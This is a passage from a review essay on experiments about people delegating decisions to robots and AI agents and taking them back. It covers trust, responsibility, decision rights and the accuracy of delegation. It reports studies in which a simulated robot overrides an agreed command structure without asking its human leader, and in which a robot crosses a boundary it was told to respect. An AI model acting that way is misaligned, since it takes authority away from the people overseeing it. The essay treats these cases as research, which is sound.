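A second Lego experiment suggests that efficiency only partly explains why people gave up the allocation to the robot. A person took the robot's place and worked at its pace. Participants believed this co-leader was planning the work, but the robot's scheduling software was secretly doing it. Planning again took less time when participants left the allocation to the co-leader, at 30 seconds compared with 220 when they did it themselves. Participants seem to have noticed, because their ratings of the team's speed and performance differed between the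 arrangements. But their willingness to work with the co-leader again did not differ significantly. If people gave up the allocation purely to save time, they should have been about as willing to give it up to a person as to a robot.

Gombolay and colleagues predicted that authority would improve people's opinion of a robot more than their opinion of a person, because people don't expect that a robot can coordinate a team. Their statistical comparison supports this, but it seems to count every pairing of a participant from one experiment with a participant from the other as a separate observation. That would explain how 48 people produced χ² values above 100, and it would also make the result look more certain than it is.

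Workload is another likely reason. Allocating 16 jobs among three workers under several constraints is much harder than choosing from a list of eight steps with no time limit, and one Lego participant called the planning "a headache". The laboratory study with 87 people complicates this explanation, because allocating took more mental effort there too, yet participants still preferred to have influence. People may accept some extra effort for control, but not five minutes of planning that makes the team slower. Participants in the laboratory study also made something real, so it is unlikely that people want control only over imaginary work.

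The experiments also differed in design and in what they measured. Tausch and Kluge's participants each saw one arrangement, so those who received a ready-made allocation never found out how much work it was to make one. The Lego participants tried all three arrangements and could compare them. A higher autonomy score is almost a restatement of what the lollipop experiment changed, since someone who has just decided who does what will naturally report more freedom to decide. A Lego participant might have felt freer when doing the planning but still preferred the robot to do it.

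Moral stakes can't explain the conflict, because a mistake with a lollipop or a Lego kit doesn't hurt anyone. They might help explain why participants in the 2025 firefighting experiment leaned towards the less autonomous agent. Testing this would require an experiment that varied the stakes within the same team and kept the workload constant.

### Decision authority over patients

The triage experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues had much higher imagined stakes. Participants first placed patients alone, then worked with an agent that advised them, shared the patients with them or placed every patient itself. When the patients were shared, participants chose which ones the agent would place, whereas the agent made that choice in the 2021 hospital study.

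After each round, participants rated their moral load, for example whether they had made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life. They reported a lower load when the agent placed everyone than in any other condition, including working alone. But they also liked this design least and found it less believable than the other two designs, and several said they felt less involved.

The test of felt control found no detectable difference (χ² = 6.17, 3 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.10), but it included only 19 people and could have missed a real one. The researchers also showed participants a sample of four decisions again afterwards, and contentment with those decisions did not differ detectably either (χ² = 3.74, p ≈ 0.29). According to the paper's abstract, however, participants could exercise more control when the agent advised them or took the patients they gave it. That claim fits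 the measured compliance with the triage guidelines, but not the ratings of how much control people felt they had.

On average, 54% of decisions followed the guidelines, and the share was lowest when participants worked alone. In the simulation, more patients survived under the two designs that left some decisions to people than under the fully autonomous one. This may be partly because people could plan ahead. Some sent a severely ill but fairly fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed free for someone in worse condition, and the agents could not adapt to such a change of plan.

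Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement over working alone. The researchers did not measure trust but recommend that future studies of control do.

### Adjusting an algorithm's answer

In other studies, people could change an algorithm's output rather than the allocation. In their 2018 paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. They were also more satisfied with the forecasting process when they could make adjustments. A 2023 replication by Cheng and Chouldechova mostly confirmed that being able to adjust forecasts makes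 people more willing to use an algorithm.

Adjusting a forecast differs from taking back a decision. Someone who changes an algorithm's forecast from 70 to 75 has seen its answer and keeps most of it. A supervisor who takes back the decision about a rescue replaces the robot's judgement entirely, usually without knowing what the robot would have chosen. A yes-or-no decision also can't be adjusted slightly. A limit on adjustments caps the damage that a person with poor judgement can do, but a button for taking decisions back has no such limit.

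The forecasting experiments are more relevant to the earlier choice of whether to hand over the forecasts at all. Participants were more willing to do so if they kept some control afterwards. The same may be true of supervisors, but those who are busy with other work may not see every answer before it takes effect, as forecasters who have chosen the algorithm do.

### Asking first or acting alone

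None of the experiments described here reports all three of trust, overrides and satisfaction with explanations both with and without the option to reassign decisions. The laboratory study by Tausch and colleagues includes the right comparison, because the system made the first allocation in two conditions and participants could revise it in only one of them. Its abstract suggests that participants were less satisfied when they had no influence over the allocation. But the abstract describes trust as a factor in satisfaction, not as an outcome of the option to reassign, and it mentions neither an override rate nor ratings of explanations.

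Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, measured trust in a setup close to letting people hand over a decision or take it back. Twenty people worked on dot-to-dot puzzles inside a taped "comfort line", which a humanoid robot had to cross to scan their progress. In two conditions the robot asked "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?", and in the other two it crossed without asking. Within each pair, it explained itself in one condition and not in the other. Every participant experienced all four conditions, and a researcher operated the robot.

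Trust was higher when the robot asked (F = 23.84, p < 0.001). The explanations had no detectable effect on trust (p = 0.49) and did not detectably change the effect of asking (p = 0.19). The trust score was the average of six questions, including whether the robot's explanation was helpful, so the experiment gives no separate result for satisfaction with the explanations.

The explanations may have failed partly because of their timing. When the robot crossed without permission, it explained why only afterwards, and one participant said an explanation at that point did not make them more comfortable. Another said the reason perhaps made them less uncomfortable but did not make the behaviour acceptable.

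In this experiment, the robot either gave the decision to the person or kept it, and people could not take over a decision it had kept. Whenever the robot kept the decision, it crossed the line, which the researchers had told participants no robot should do. Several participants said that the crossing surprised or confused them. Trust may therefore have been lower because the robot broke a rule rather than because it decided alone. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed a robot that decided by itself to stay outside the line.

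### Returning authority after a robot oversteps

In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis from Delft, Kroon (2025) studied whether a robot can regain trust by giving up authority. Thirty people each led a simulated rescue team with two robots. RescueBot explored independently, while HelperBot followed the participant's orders. The team agreed at the start that the participant controlled HelperBot. After about four minutes, RescueBot broke this agreement and, without asking the participant, ordered HelperBot to assist it.

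RescueBot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also began recommending actions instead of announcing them. These participants got a button that stopped it from requesting HelperBot's help, and pressing the button again lifted the ban. All participants rated their trust three times.

| Group | Before RescueBot overstepped | Just afterwards | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
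| Promise and change of authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

After the attempted repair, trust fell by a further 1.4 points in the group that received only the promise and by 6.6 points in the group with the change of authority, although the thesis gives the second figure as 5.9. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.15).

The earlier ratings give a rough indication of how much of that difference could be chance. RescueBot behaved the same way towards both groups until the second rating, yet by then trust had fallen by 6.2 points in one group and 2.1 in the other, a gap of about four points. Over the whole task, trust fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 7.6 and 8.8 points.

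Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it to ban cooperation. Eight of those nine later lifted the ban at least once, and five finished the task with cooperation allowed. Many participants evidently wanted to intervene, but often only for a while. A study that recorded only the final setting would have missed five of the nine people who used the button.

Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of what RescueBot had done wrong. Using it could also mean more work, because a participant who banned the robots from cooperating might have to help RescueBot in person with jobs that needed two. Workload was slightly higher in the group with the button (5.56 compared with 5.07), but the difference was not significant. The simulation also slowed down towards the end, from about a tenth of a second per step to over a second. That could have lowered the final ratings in both groups,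 regardless of what RescueBot said or did.

Of the experiments described here, Kroon's comes closest to adding a control and recording both trust and how often people used it. But the button came with a less autonomous robot and a longer promise, so even a clear difference in trust would not have shown which of the three caused it. The experiment also had no group in which RescueBot overstepped and then made no attempt at repair, so the promise may have prevented a larger fall in trust.

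## Why people keep decisions or give them to an agent

In Kroon's experiment, nine people banned the robots from cooperating, and eight of them later lifted the ban. People can want control over an agent without wanting to make every decision themselves. They may like deciding for its own sake, but they may also prefer to avoid responsibility for a choice that could turn out badly. Economists have measured both motives with real money, mostly by asking people to choose once whether to delegate and not letting them take the decision back.

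### Paying to keep a choice

The right to decide is usually useful because it lets people pick the option they like best. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a way to measure whether people also value this right for its own sake, and found that the large majority of their participants did. However, participants' decisions also affected other people, so some may have valued power over others as well as their own freedom.

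In *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) designed a simpler test in which only the participant's own payment was at stake. They looked for two lotteries that the participant liked equally, then measured how much the participant would pay to choose between them instead of letting another person choose.

Suppose one lottery gives 600 points with a probability of 25% and 1,600 points with a probability of 75%, and another gives 600 or 2,100 points with equal probability. Both average 1,350 points, so someone who cares only about the average loses nothing if a stranger picks the lottery. If they still give up 70 points to pick it themselves, lowering their average to 1,280, the choice is worth 70 points to them.

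The 1,422 people in an online study valued choosing for themselves at an average of 5.2% of the decision's total value, or about 70 points in this example. About 54% would give up points to choose, 19% would give up nothing, and 27% would give up points to avoid choosing. When a coin toss replaced the other person, the average fell by half, although 46.7% would still give up points to choose.

People therefore seem to mind losing a choice more when another person gets it. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, reached a somewhat different conclusion from experiments in France and Japan. Of the three motives they tested, only the desire for self-reliance was significant, not the desires for power or for independence from others. If people want to rely on themselves, it should matter little whether a person, a coin or an AI agent would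 decide instead.

### Reluctance to delegate to people as well as AI

A person who refuses to delegate to an AI agent may distrust AI or dislike delegating to anyone. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, separated these explanations by measuring each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They ran two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting.

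Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human agent, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a general wish to decide for oneself. The preference for the AI fits the coin result, in which people also gave up control more readily when no other person received it.

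People may keep decisions from both agents because they want to decide for themselves, but also because they overrate their own ability. In an earlier paper, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf varied the money participants received for ceding control to an algorithm, with and without information about its performance. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) summarises their work as showing that information about performance increases reliance on AI but rarely removes the desire for control.

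In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, participants often wrote that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some oversight or final authority. People who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. The uses were hypothetical, and the survey did not test whether being able to take decisions back would make people delegate more.

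### Giving away a donation decision

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied the wish to avoid responsibility in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants chose between two donations that the researchers would make in their name: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. If they did nothing within 20 seconds, the money went to the net. There was no obvious right answer. In the first study, 44% of those who made the choice themselves picked the net and 56% picked the vitamins.

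In the experiments, all participants could delegate the donation decision before choosing. Half could delegate it to an AI and the other half to another participant, whose own choice they would copy. Those who delegated would not find out which donation resulted.

In the first study, which had 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the person. In the second, which had larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.32% to the person. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

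Participants might have avoided the human delegate because they didn't want to burden someone else. Hüholt and Szech tested this with another 592 people, some of whom read that the other person had already decided and would not have to do anything more. This reassurance made almost no difference, as 11.6% delegated to the person with it and 11% without it. By comparison, 18.6% delegated to the AI.

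The second study also varied whether the decision had real consequences. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten in the real version and made no donation in the hypothetical one. Afterwards, everyone, including those who had only been offered a human delegate, rated how capable they thought AI was of making moral decisions.

| Available delegate | Consequences | Share who delegated | Rating of AI's moral capability (1 to 5) |
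|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Real | 29.74% | 2.81 |
| AI | Hypothetical | 25.92% | 2.63 |
| Person | Real | 15.93% | 2.47 |
| Person | Hypothetical | 20.67% | 2.47 |

Hüholt and Szech predicted that people would delegate more when the consequences were real, because they would have more responsibility to escape. Overall, they did not (22.78% with real consequences, 23.30% without). Delegation to the AI rose by 3.8 percentage points, but delegation to the person fell by 4.7. More than half of the growth in the gap between the two therefore came from people becoming less willing to leave a real donation to a stranger. Hüholt and Szech suggest that these people felt that if a human was going to decide, it should be them, which is closer to wanting to keep control than to wanting to escape responsibility.

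The paper also describes delegation to AI as 40% less likely when the consequences were hypothetical. That figure compares the effect of the stakes on delegation to the AI with their effect on delegation to the person. The rate of delegation to the AI was about 13% lower, at 25.92% when the consequences were hypothetical and 29.74% when they were real.

### Did people delegate to feel less responsible?

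Participants rated how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and how strong a moral obligation they had to make the decision. The published regression implies these combined averages, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Available delegate | Kept the decision | Delegated it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 | 1.00 |
| Person | 3.97 | 3.21 | 0.76 |

People who kept the decision felt more responsible than people who delegated it, and this difference was larger when the delegate was an AI than when it was a person (p < 0.001). About two-thirds of the extra difference comes from people who kept the decision, who felt more responsible if they had turned down an AI than if they had turned down a person. People who delegated gave similar ratings in both cases.

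Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that they can't tell whether delegating lowered people's sense of responsibility or whether people who felt less responsible were more likely to delegate. If delegating had caused the differences in the table, average responsibility should have been about 0.14 points lower in the group offered an AI than in the group offered a person, because more people delegated to the AI and their ratings would have dropped more. The averages were almost identical, at 3.85 and 3.83. That is easier to explain if people who felt less responsible chose to delegate. But turning down an AI may also have made some people feel more responsible, which would have offset a drop caused by delegating.

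The reasons people gave also offer only limited support for the idea that responsibility explains the AI's popularity. In the first study, 68 people delegated to the AI and 27 to the person. About the same number in each group said they wanted to hand over responsibility (13 and 12). But 30 of those who chose the AI thought it would make a better decision, compared with just one of those who chose the person. Yet participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on other participants' choices, so it imitated people much like the human delegate.

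Hüholt and Szech think this answer may partly be an excuse. People would find it hard to justify leaving a moral choice to a random stranger, but they can tell themselves that an AI knows better. In the second study, 41.0% of people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. Those who struggled may have wanted to escape the decision, or may have thought that someone else would handle it better.

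### Avoiding blame from others

Delegating to a machine can also protect people from others' blame, regardless of how they feel themselves. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), participants' answers to logic puzzles determined another person's payment. Depending on their group, participants could delegate to a person or to an algorithm instead of using their own answers. The researchers set the algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room. Irlenbusch reports that people who delegated to the algorithm were treated more leniently after a bad outcome, while those who delegated to a person got no comparable benefit.

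People also cheat more when they can have an AI do it for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that 95% of people were honest when they did a task themselves, about 75% when they gave an AI explicit rules, and only 12–16% when they instructed it another way. Irlenbusch attributes the greater dishonesty with less direct instructions to ambiguity about what the person intended. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) adds that many participants later wanted to do the tasks themselves again, so people who have used an agent to avoid responsibility may still want the decision back.

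In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. About 35% involved ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the other person significantly less than those who didn't. Some of them may have planned to give less anyway. Giving less also let them keep more money. Hüholt and Szech's participants gained nothing from either donation, so a wish to profit without feeling guilty can't explain their results.

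Whether people delegate to avoid responsibility should depend on who gets the blame. Irlenbusch points out that people who must answer for the outcome may reasonably hesitate to give up authority. Participants in the donation experiment answered to nobody. Verhagen and colleagues recommend that a firefighting supervisor remain responsible for what the robot does. Such a supervisor can't avoid official blame by leaving a rescue to the robot, and may prefer to make the decision. Some participants in the 2025 firefighting experiment mentioned responsibility as a reason for taking decisions back.

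### Does the option to delegate change how people rate AI?

In Hüholt and Szech's experiment, real consequences raised the average rating of AI's capability from 2.63 to 2.81 (p < 0.001) when people could delegate to an AI. When they could delegate to a person instead, the average was 2.47 with or without real consequences. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so these differences probably did not exist beforehand.

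The increase is small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random person facing real consequences would give a higher rating than one facing hypothetical ones about 55% of the time.

Hüholt and Szech interpret the increase as motivated reasoning. People want to be rid of difficult decisions, so they persuade themselves that the AI is good at making them. They have little reason to do this if nothing is at stake, and none if the AI isn't available.

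A simpler explanation is that the option to delegate to an AI draws people's attention to AI. Those who could delegate to a person may not have thought about AI until the questions at the end, while those who could delegate to an AI had just considered letting it decide. This would explain why ratings were already higher with an AI delegate when the consequences were hypothetical (2.63 compared with 2.47). It would explain the further rise to 2.81 only if people thought harder about the AI when the donation was real, and thinking harder made it look better.

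Other details of the results are inconclusive. Of the three statements combined in the rating, real consequences had the clearest effect on the most general one, that AI can make good moral decisions. They had the weakest effect on the statement that an AI could make a better decision than the participant in this situation, although that belief would have been the best excuse for delegating. On the other hand, real consequences led people to rate AI's capacity for feelings slightly higher, but not its capacity for thinking and planning. Attention alone would probably have changed both ratings. Hüholt and Szech argue that people think machines lack the feelings needed for moral decisions, which would make AI's capacity for feelings the natural belief to adjust.

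The higher ratings came mostly from the people who delegated. In the groups offered an AI, those who delegated rated AI 3.50 on average, and those who kept the decision rated it 2.42. People who kept the decision when offered a human delegate rated AI almost the same, at 2.41. People who delegated may have rated AI higher to justify their choice, but the same pattern could also arise if having the option to delegate improved most people's opinion of AI and those with the most favourable opinions then delegated.

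A better test would add a group who could not delegate their donation decision but who read that an AI would make the same decision for somebody else. If attention is enough, this group should rate AI as highly as those who can delegate. If people are looking for an excuse, this group should rate AI lower.

Either explanation is a problem for researchers who measure trust after people have had the option to delegate. When the consequences were real, ratings were 0.34 points higher for an AI delegate than for a human one. Scaled to the trust questionnaire's range of 0 to 7, that difference would be about 0.6 points, which is larger than the 0.37-point gap in moral trust between the two firefighting agents. The effect would probably be smaller for a supervisor who had watched the robot work for 15 minutes, because they would have better evidence about its abilities.

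The two explanations also make different predictions about adding a button to reassign decisions. A firefighting supervisor is already paying attention to the robot, so if attention explains the higher ratings, the button should make little difference to trust. If people adjust their beliefs to justify their choices, a supervisor has a reason to rate the robot highly after leaving a rescue to it and poorly after taking one back. Trust scores collected after the task could then partly result from those choices. Researchers could check this by also measuring trust after supervisors have watched the robot work but before they learn they can reassign its decisions.

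### Why people object to moral machines and still use them

In surveys, people mostly oppose letting machines make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, found this aversion in driving, legal, medical and military scenarios, even when the decision turned out well. They attribute it partly to the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. According to Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass*, 32% of participants opposed even an advisory role for machines, and people barely preferred an expert machine to an average doctor. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, presented ten scenarios, most involving serious risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries. A strong majority in each country preferred a human to decide.

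These findings conflict less with the donation experiments than they seem to. Even when an AI was available, 83% of participants in the first study and 72% in the second kept the decision. On average, they also rated AI's moral capability below the scale's midpoint. Delegating to AI was more popular than delegating to another participant, but much less popular than deciding for oneself. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found the same order of preference. In Bigman and Gray's medical comparison, by contrast, the human alternative was a doctor, whom people have more reason to trust than a random participant in an online study.

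Whether people want a human to decide also depends on their role in the decision. Someone answering a survey can insist on a human decision-maker without having to make the decision. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment about a fictional layoff in which people affected by the decision wanted a human to make it, while interviews suggested that people who delegated to AI mainly wanted relief from responsibility. A supervisor might therefore want a human to decide about their own rescue but be glad to let the robot decide about a stranger's.

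The effect of the stakes is less clear. Survey questions are hypothetical, but that can't fully explain why the survey results differ from those of the donation experiment, where participants preferred the AI to the person even when no money would change hands. The way the choice was presented also made little difference. In half of the first study, participants chose which of two donations to destroy, and about as many delegated as when they chose which one to make. But a mistaken donation still helps a child, whereas many of the survey scenarios involved serious harm. To show whether people become less willing to use AI when more is at stake, an experiment would have to vary the severity of the harm and keep people's role the same.

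Asking people who should decide is also different from asking them about a particular decision. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They showed no overall preference for agreeing with either source, so people can object to AI making moral decisions and still find its reasoning acceptable. The donation participants saw neither the AI's choice nor its reasoning, so they had nothing specific to object to.

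Participants in the donation study also had to click one button to delegate or another to decide for themselves, whereas a supervisor can leave a decision with the firefighting robot without considering who should make it.

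## Whether people hand over the right decisions

The choice between charity donations in Hüholt and Szech's study had no right answer, so the study could not show whether participants were right to delegate it. Researchers can check whether people give an agent the decisions it is better at when those decisions have a right answer, as many do.

### A rule for handing over

Let *P* be the person's chance of getting a decision right, *A* the agent's chance, and *c* the cost of handing over. The person should hand over the decision if

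*A* − *P* > *c*

If *c* is 0.10, for example, handing over the decision is worthwhile only when the agent's chance of being right is more than 10 percentage points higher than the person's. In *c*, the person can include the time it takes to brief the agent and any value they place on control or on staying responsible. The rule treats all errors as equally bad. If some do more harm than others, the person should compare expected harm instead.

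Suppose someone has 100 cases to decide, 50 easy and 50 hard, and there is no penalty for handing cases to an AI agent. On the easy cases, the person is right 90% of the time and the agent 85%. On the hard cases, the person is right 50% of the time and the agent 75%. Under the rule, the person keeps the easy cases and hands over the hard ones.

| What happens | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Total right |
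|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides everything | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| The agent decides everything | 42.5 | 37.5 | 80 |
| The person hands over all 50 hard cases | 45 | 37.5 | 82.5 |
| The person hands over only 10 hard cases | 45 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| The person hands over 50 cases at random | 43.75 | 31.25 | 75 |

As with take-backs, the number of cases someone hands over says little about how well they choose them.

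A person working alone would get 70 answers right, and each hard case they hand over adds 0.25 to that. They have to hand over 40 of the 50 hard cases to match the 80 the agent gets alone. If the agent already decides everything, letting a person choose which cases to keep can reduce the number of right answers, even though the person is better than the agent at half of the cases.

### People misjudge their own ability

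Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people were poor at choosing what to hand over. In their first experiment, online workers sorted 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten possible categories for each. The researchers randomly assigned 154 people to have a button for handing any image to an image-recognition agent, and another 149 to work without one. Participants knew how accurate the agent was overall but didn't see its answers. The experiment is rare in varying whether people could hand over decisions at all, but it measured accuracy, not trust.

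| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the button | 71.7% |
| People with the button | 74.0% |
| The agent alone | 77.0% |
| The agent, giving some images to people | 87.0% |

The button raised accuracy by just over two percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). People who had the button still did worse than the agent alone. If each image had gone to the person or the agent, whichever would get it right, accuracy would have been 89.9%.

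The agent came close to that figure by giving an image to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Fügener and colleagues calculated this result afterwards by pairing the agent with 146 people who had each classified all the images. Only three of the pairs did worse than the agent alone. The rule worked because the agent's estimates were realistic. Its average estimate was 76.9%, and it classified 77 of the 100 images correctly.

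People could have used a similar rule, handing over the images they were unsure about and keeping the rest. Handing over an image you would get wrong can't lower your score, however bad the agent is. Participants roughly followed this rule on easy images. According to the researchers' regression, about 18% of people handed over an image that 70% of people could classify, and only about 2% handed over one that everybody could. But on harder images, the rate hardly changed with difficulty. About 18% handed over an image that only 30% of people could classify, and about 19% handed over one that nearly 70% could.

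In a second experiment with 453 people, all participants could use the agent and rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which images to hand over, a second was advised to hand over every image they were not fully certain about, and in a third the software applied that strategy automatically. The advice made people hand over far more images but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, which was not significant. When the software applied the strategy, accuracy rose by 2.7 points (p = 0.048). Neither of these two groups did detectably better than the agent alone.

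Fügener and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people could not tell what they knew from what they didn't, and that reluctance to use AI does not explain the results. People readily followed the advice in the second experiment, which supports the point about reluctance. However, people's certainty did partly track their accuracy. Among images that people in the free-choice group kept, they were right about 43% of the time when their certainty rating was lowest and 87% when it was highest. They could rank images roughly by difficulty, but too imprecisely to gain much over an agent that was right 77% of the time.

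These results favour letting the agent make the first allocation, as the firefighting robot does. But an agent that misjudges how likely it is to be right would lose this advantage, and the firefighting robot doesn't allocate decisions on that basis.

### Learning how good the agent is

A person applying the rule also needs to know how good the agent is, and often has to learn this by watching it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how quickly people learn this. They had 240 people do ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. In every round, participants either answered or let the agent answer, then saw the correct answer and the agent's. They also estimated the chance that the agent would be right next time.

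The researchers wrote the agent's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. All participants could hand any round to the agent. Each task had only one accuracy level, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task.

Biswas and colleagues compared people's estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. In this experiment, the correct revision after an answer is

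change = (*f* − *m*) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the correct belief before that answer, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including the new one. *n* measures how firmly the person held their original belief, as a number of imaginary earlier answers.

Suppose a supervisor initially believes that an agent is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen four answers. The agent's first answer is wrong. The correct change is (0 − 0.60) ÷ (4 + 1) = −0.12, so the supervisor's belief should fall to 48%. Participants made about 52% of the correct change on average, so this supervisor's belief would fall only to about 54%.

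A supervisor who would be right 50% of the time on their own should keep the next case if they believe the agent is right 48% of the time, but would hand it over if they believe the figure is 54%. After a second wrong answer, the correct belief would be 40%, and the slower supervisor would reach 49.6% and stop handing cases over. People who update slowly also take longer to start handing cases to an agent that turns out to be better than they thought.

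The 52% figure may exaggerate how slowly people revise their beliefs. To estimate *n*, the researchers asked participants how they would change their belief if the agent's next answer were right and how they would change it if the answer were wrong. People answer such questions imprecisely, and errors in *n* tend to push the estimated rate below 100% even if people revise correctly. The strictest analysis also excluded more than half of the rounds, partly because some participants gave inconsistent answers to these questions. Less strict analyses gave similar rates of 47% to 49%, but they rely on the same kind of answers.

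Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone whose final estimate was 10 points higher in one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, because a person who doesn't know how an agent works can reasonably take its skill at one task as weak evidence about another. But carry-over could still mislead people here, for instance if they saw the agent do well on pictures and then let it check their grammar.

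### Believed accuracy and self-confidence

In their abstract, the researchers attribute delegation mainly to how accurate people believed the agent was, and less to people's confidence in themselves. Their joint analysis shows effects closer in size than this suggests, with coefficients of 1.92 (standard error 0.32) for belief in the agent and −1.54 (standard error 0.34) for self-confidence. A belief 10 points higher therefore raised the odds of handing over by about 21%, while self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. The two should matter equally under the delegation rule, which depends only on the difference between *A* and *P*. The estimates are too uncertain to rule that out.

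Participants departed more clearly from the rule by reacting only weakly to either. If someone had a 50% chance of handing over a case, and their belief in the agent rose from 50% to 90% with nothing else changed, the analysis implies that their chance of handing it over would rise only to about 68%. Someone who followed the rule strictly would hand over every case in which the agent seemed better by more than the cost. Participants may have kept some of these cases because they enjoyed answering, or because they didn't treat their own estimates as very reliable.

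### Information about the cases and the agent

A designer could try to improve these judgements by telling people more. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 240 people who had to predict whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each American's age, education, occupation and working hours. They first decided which of 12 cases to hand over, without seeing the agent's predictions. They then classified all 12 themselves so that the researchers could measure how well they would have done alone.

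All participants could hand over cases to the agent. The researchers gave four groups different information beforehand. One group got no extra information. Another saw how income varied with each characteristic, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. A third saw how accurate the agent was for different kinds of people, and the last group saw both.

| Extra information | Gain in team accuracy over no information |
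|---|---|
| About incomes | 1.7 points |
| About the agent's accuracy | 2.5 points |
| Both | 7.2 points |

Only the gain with both kinds of information was significant (p = 0.003), at slightly less than one extra correct case per person. Spitzer and colleagues also report that people handed over fewer cases when they had information about incomes, and more when they had information about the agent.

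The delegation rule suggests why people might need both kinds of information. Information about incomes helps a person judge their own chance of classifying a case correctly, and information about the agent helps them judge the agent's chance. With only one kind, they have to guess the other chance. But the experiment doesn't prove this explanation. Information about incomes can also make people better at the task, which would raise the team's score even if they handed over the same cases. And the separate gains add up to 4.2 points, so with about 60 people per group, the remaining 3 points could be due to chance.

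### Delegating and taking advice in a quiz tournament

People have more information when they see an agent's answer before deciding whether to use it than when they delegate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of decision in the same people. In 24 quiz matches, 23 experienced players competed in teams. Each team had two AI agents it had picked from a pool of 16 built by different developers, and initially knew nothing about them.

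On the first type of question, any player or agent could interrupt and answer as soon as they were confident. A wrong answer could cost the team points and shut it out of the question. Teams delegated answering to an agent by leaving it unmuted. They could take back its permission to answer by muting it between questions, but they could not unmute it until the next game. One agent interrupted a question after a few words about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

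On the second type of question, the team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation, even if it had muted that agent, and gave a final answer. A team could therefore mute an agent to stop it from acting alone and still use its advice.

The researchers recorded 387 decisions about delegation and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer. They didn't assign any team to play without the mute option, so the study can't show what the option changed.

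#### Muting too late

Gor and colleagues compared each decision to mute with the best possible timing, calculated with full knowledge of the questions and how the agent would answer. Only 9% of these decisions came at the best time, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came an average of 9.8 questions too soon in a 20-question game. They also report that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average. This is inconsistent with the other figures, because the early decisions could shift the average by only about 1.8 questions (0.18 × 9.8), and the late ones would partly offset that.

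Muting late is partly unavoidable because teams usually learn that an agent is bad from its mistakes. The points that teams earned are a fairer measure. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their agents active throughout, and that those eight captured 79% of the largest possible gain. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points that its agents would have won.

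#### Mistakes in taking advice

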